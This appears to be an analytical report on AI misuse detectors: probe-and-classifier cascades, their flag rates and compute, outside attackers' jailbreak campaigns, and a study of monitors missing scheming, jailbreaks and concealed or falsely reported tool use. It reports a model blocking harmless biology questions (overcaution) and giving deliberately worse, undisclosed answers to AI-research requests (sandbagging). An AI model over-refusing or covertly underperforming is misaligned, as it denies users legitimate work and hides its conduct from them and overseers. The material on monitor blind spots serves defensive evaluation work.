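With equal weights, the probe has a large loss on the harmful exchange because it scored the opening as harmless. With softmax weights, the last position has 99.5% of the weight, so the low scores on the opening hardly affect the loss. In the harmless exchange, softmax weighting nearly triples the loss from the confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop a reply. If the probe gives every position in a harmful exchange a logit of −4, the softmax weights are equal and the loss is 4.02, so training still corrects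 a complete miss.

The weights have a similar form to those in the KL version of the partial AUC loss, but they compare positions within one exchange instead of ranking safe exchanges against unsafe ones.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Smoothing and softmax weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. The best probe read every layer and let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Its recall may not be 98.6%, because an attack also fails when the model's reply contains nothing harmful. The probe nearly matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

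### From 5.5% escalated to 0.05% flagged

The production system is a cascade with a probe as its first stage. Of every million queries, the probe escalates about 55,000 to the Haiku-based classifier, and the system flags about 500. The second stage therefore clears about 99% of the queries it receives.

The second stage doesn't discard the probe's score. The final logit is

0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

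If the probe scores an exchange 3 and the classifier scores it −2, the final logit is 0.75. Strong evidence from one detector can therefore outweigh mild doubt from the other. In the tests on attackers' exchanges, combining a probe with the Haiku-based classifier did much better than combining that classifier with another separate one. The Haiku-based classifier's scores also correlated less with the probe's than with the other classifier's, so the probe probably supplies information that the classifiers miss. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these tests on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

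Combining monitors didn't help in Karne's study. Either monitor could raise a flag, so false alarms from both used up the false-positive budget. Averaging the detectors' logits instead can cancel a false alarm that only one of them raises.

The cascade formula accounts for most of the saving in compute. An earlier cascade used a first-stage classifier that needed a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. It therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. A probe needs almost no compute. On one openly published model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With a probe and 5.5% escalation, the cascade's compute falls to about 5.5%, an eightfold reduction from the earlier cascade that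 matches the published figure.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier that detects only whether content is about biology, then passes biology content to a classifier that needs more compute. The first classifier misses a dangerous biology request only if it fails to recognise the topic, but it also escalates every harmless biology question. Anthropic's first stage instead detects attempts to get harmful information. Google's probe for Gemini is hard to compare with either system because Kramár and colleagues didn't set its threshold to a fixed false positive rate.

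### What the 0.05% counts

The 0.05% is a flag rate, so it includes correct flags. If 100 queries in a million were real misuse and the system caught all of them, 400 of its 500 flags would be false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many flags were correct.

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, in which the detector scores real queries alongside the system already in place. The table compares the detector with three earlier systems by the same researchers. The compute column shows compute relative to the system with separate prompt and reply classifiers.

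| System | Compute | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% below the original's 0.38%. But the drop is only about a third when compared with the researchers' own version of the original design, which refused 0.073% of queries. The final system also refuses more queries than the two systems in between. Its clearest advantage is that it uses little compute. The four systems ran on different traffic, so the detectors may not be the cause of differences of one or two hundredths of a percentage point.

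A threshold set on public conversations can evidently be too strict or too loose for other traffic. The researchers set the thresholds of the two earliest systems, and of the classifier cascade's second stage, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but in production those three systems flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%. Karne's thresholds flagged too much when moved from WildChat to LMSYS-Chat.

The evidence on misses comes from paid attackers. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's on an automated grading rubric. The final system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, at one in 198,000 attempts, but the difference could be due to chance. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, the 14 weaknesses would split between them at least this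 favourably about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, which makes the counts harder to compare.

No paid attacker found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the reward programme found such methods against the earlier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. These tests show how hard it is to develop a general attack, but they can't measure what share of ordinary misuse gets through.

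### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of a broad boundary

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first widely available model in its Mythos class (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). According to ForkLog's *Anthropic Unveils Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model's classifiers checked for sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* says that users were notified each time.

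Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the company's launch statement that they "trigger, on average, in less than five percent of sessions". That limit is 100 times the earlier system's 0.05%, but the two figures use different units and cover different topics. If each session had 20 queries and flags were independent across queries, flagging 5% of sessions would correspond to flagging about 0.26% of queries.

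The average over all sessions can also be low when the rate for one group of users is high. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback to the weaker model, the average could still be below 5%. Complaints soon suggested that biology users were affected much more than others. Claburn reported that customers were having harmless requests refused, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. The article described Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

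*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal outside test, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

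The test's overall block rate of 36% reflects its choice of questions, half of which came from the four affected subjects, so the differences between subjects are more informative. Even with only 15 questions, the 95% lower limit on the block rate for high-school biology is 82%. The 45 questions in unrelated subjects give an upper limit of about 6%, so the true rate there could be far above 0.05%. The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block produced an error instead of an answer from the weaker model. Such an error could stop an automated task entirely.

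Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Legitimate and dangerous research can look alike, and a capable attacker can disguise dangerous research as legitimate. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

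A hypothetical calculation shows why Anthropic might accept so many false alarms. Suppose the broad classifier caused 20,000 needless fallbacks per million sessions, and each cost a user $1. That $20,000 would be worthwhile if the classifier reduced the chance of those million sessions leading to a $100 billion catastrophe by more than 1 in 5 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the decision rests on judgement. The $1 estimate is also far too low for a biologist who loses access to the best model for medical research, and Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

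The critics' case is strongest for high-school questions. Blocking a question about why tall giraffes survive can prevent very little harm, and a classifier that blocks it more reliably than virology questions isn't separating dangerous knowledge from ordinary teaching. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, and describes these blocks as part of a safety margin that it left wide until it could train a better classifier.

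The August update narrowed that margin. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but retraining can in principle lower the scores of harmless questions without lowering those of dangerous ones.

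The published figures don't show whether it did, because the 85% figure includes both correct and false fallbacks, and Anthropic gives no miss rate for the old or new classifier. It says only that the new one still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work with both beneficial and dangerous applications). To judge the update, an operator would need both classifiers' recall on the same set of dangerous requests.

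After the update, Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic didn't consider it usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's page on a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that many biology and cybersecurity queries still go to weaker models, and that researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Verifying users this way reduces false alarms for legitimate experts without relaxing the threshold for everyone else.

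A separate dispute arose because Fable 5, at launch, gave deliberately worse answers to requests that appeared to involve building advanced language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguards visible. A low false positive rate is hard to check when safeguards are hidden, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

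### Recall on unfamiliar misbehaviour

Developers can't collect examples of failures they haven't thought of. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how detectors perform on such failures. The researchers, from Berkeley, Haize Labs and Google DeepMind, couldn't be sure what existing detectors had seen in training, so they trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then tested the detectors on those seven kinds.

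They also tried adding an anomaly detector, which measures how much a conversation differs from the training data instead of whether it looks unsafe. Their best single one used the Mahalanobis distance,

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the detector's internal activations at the last token, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those activations over safe training conversations. The distance is large when activations depart from the mean in a direction that rarely varies among safe conversations. The combined score is the detector's own score plus λ times the distance. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't lower recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation.

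The table shows recall for a detector based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. At the threshold used, the detector flags 1% of safe conversations that resemble the training data.

| Unsafe conversations | Detector alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
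| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The published averages include the familiar conversations in the first row. Excluding these conversations lowers recall by about seven points but slightly increases the gain from the anomaly detector. The averages also don't show that both kinds of detector caught almost none of the insecure code or dishonest tool use.

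Anomaly detection helps least when the false-positive budget is small. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. The safe test set had 2,160 conversations, so about 11 of them determine the 0.5% threshold, and the 1.2-point gain could be noise. (In the table with these figures, the combined detector's recall at a 1% rate is 43.1%, slightly below the main result.)

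Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the detector alone flagged none, but the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. If Swahili made up 1% of an operator's safe traffic, these false alarms would nearly double an overall false positive rate of 1%. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to the anomaly detector's training data cut the rate for Swahili to 7.6% without reducing recall. That is still far over a 1% budget, and the operator can apply this fix only after noticing which group the detector is flagging.

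A milder option was to prompt a language model to rate its certainty that a conversation was acceptable, and add its uncertainty to the detector's score. This raised the published average only to 41.2%, but it flagged just 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, so it may be the better choice for an operator with varied traffic.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would help. They held out each kind of misbehaviour in turn, trained one detector on the other six kinds together, and compared it with six detectors trained on one kind each. The single detector caught 82% of scheming, compared with 58% caught by at least one of the six. The six did better on jailbreaks, catching 69% to the single detector's 61%. They concluded that variety helps with some failures but not reliably. However, each of the six detectors was allowed a 1% false positive rate, so together they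 could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. The single detector would probably compare more favourably at an equal false positive rate.

### Carrying training from one domain to another

Martin and Roger found more encouraging results when the new task was close to the old one. Their work comes from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, so it isn't independent of the company's other research. They trained Qwen3 models to answer a written classification question, then tested them on a different one. Training a model to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks improved its AUROC at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents 75% as much as training directly on agent examples did. Adding cyberattack examples still helped even when they outnumbered the agent examples by 14 to 1.

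This could help an operator with few examples of the behaviour it wants to catch. But the 75% refers to AUROC, which may be a poor predictor of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

The training also produced two kinds of error. Some models ignored a new question when the text resembled their training data. For example, a model trained to flag cyberattack requests kept flagging them when asked whether the user was French. Models also applied the original question too broadly, flagging chemical harm and misinformation when asked only about cyberattacks.

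General instruction tuning largely corrected both errors when it followed the classification training. Mixing the two kinds of data worked poorly, because each classification example contributes only one token to the loss. In one experiment, the classification examples contributed 3,000 tokens and the general examples about 800 million.

If a policy covers only cyberattacks, flags on related kinds of harm are false alarms. A calibration set of everyday conversations may contain too few of these harms to reveal the problem. An operator who adapts a detector from another domain should therefore also test it on outputs that the old policy prohibits and the new one allows.
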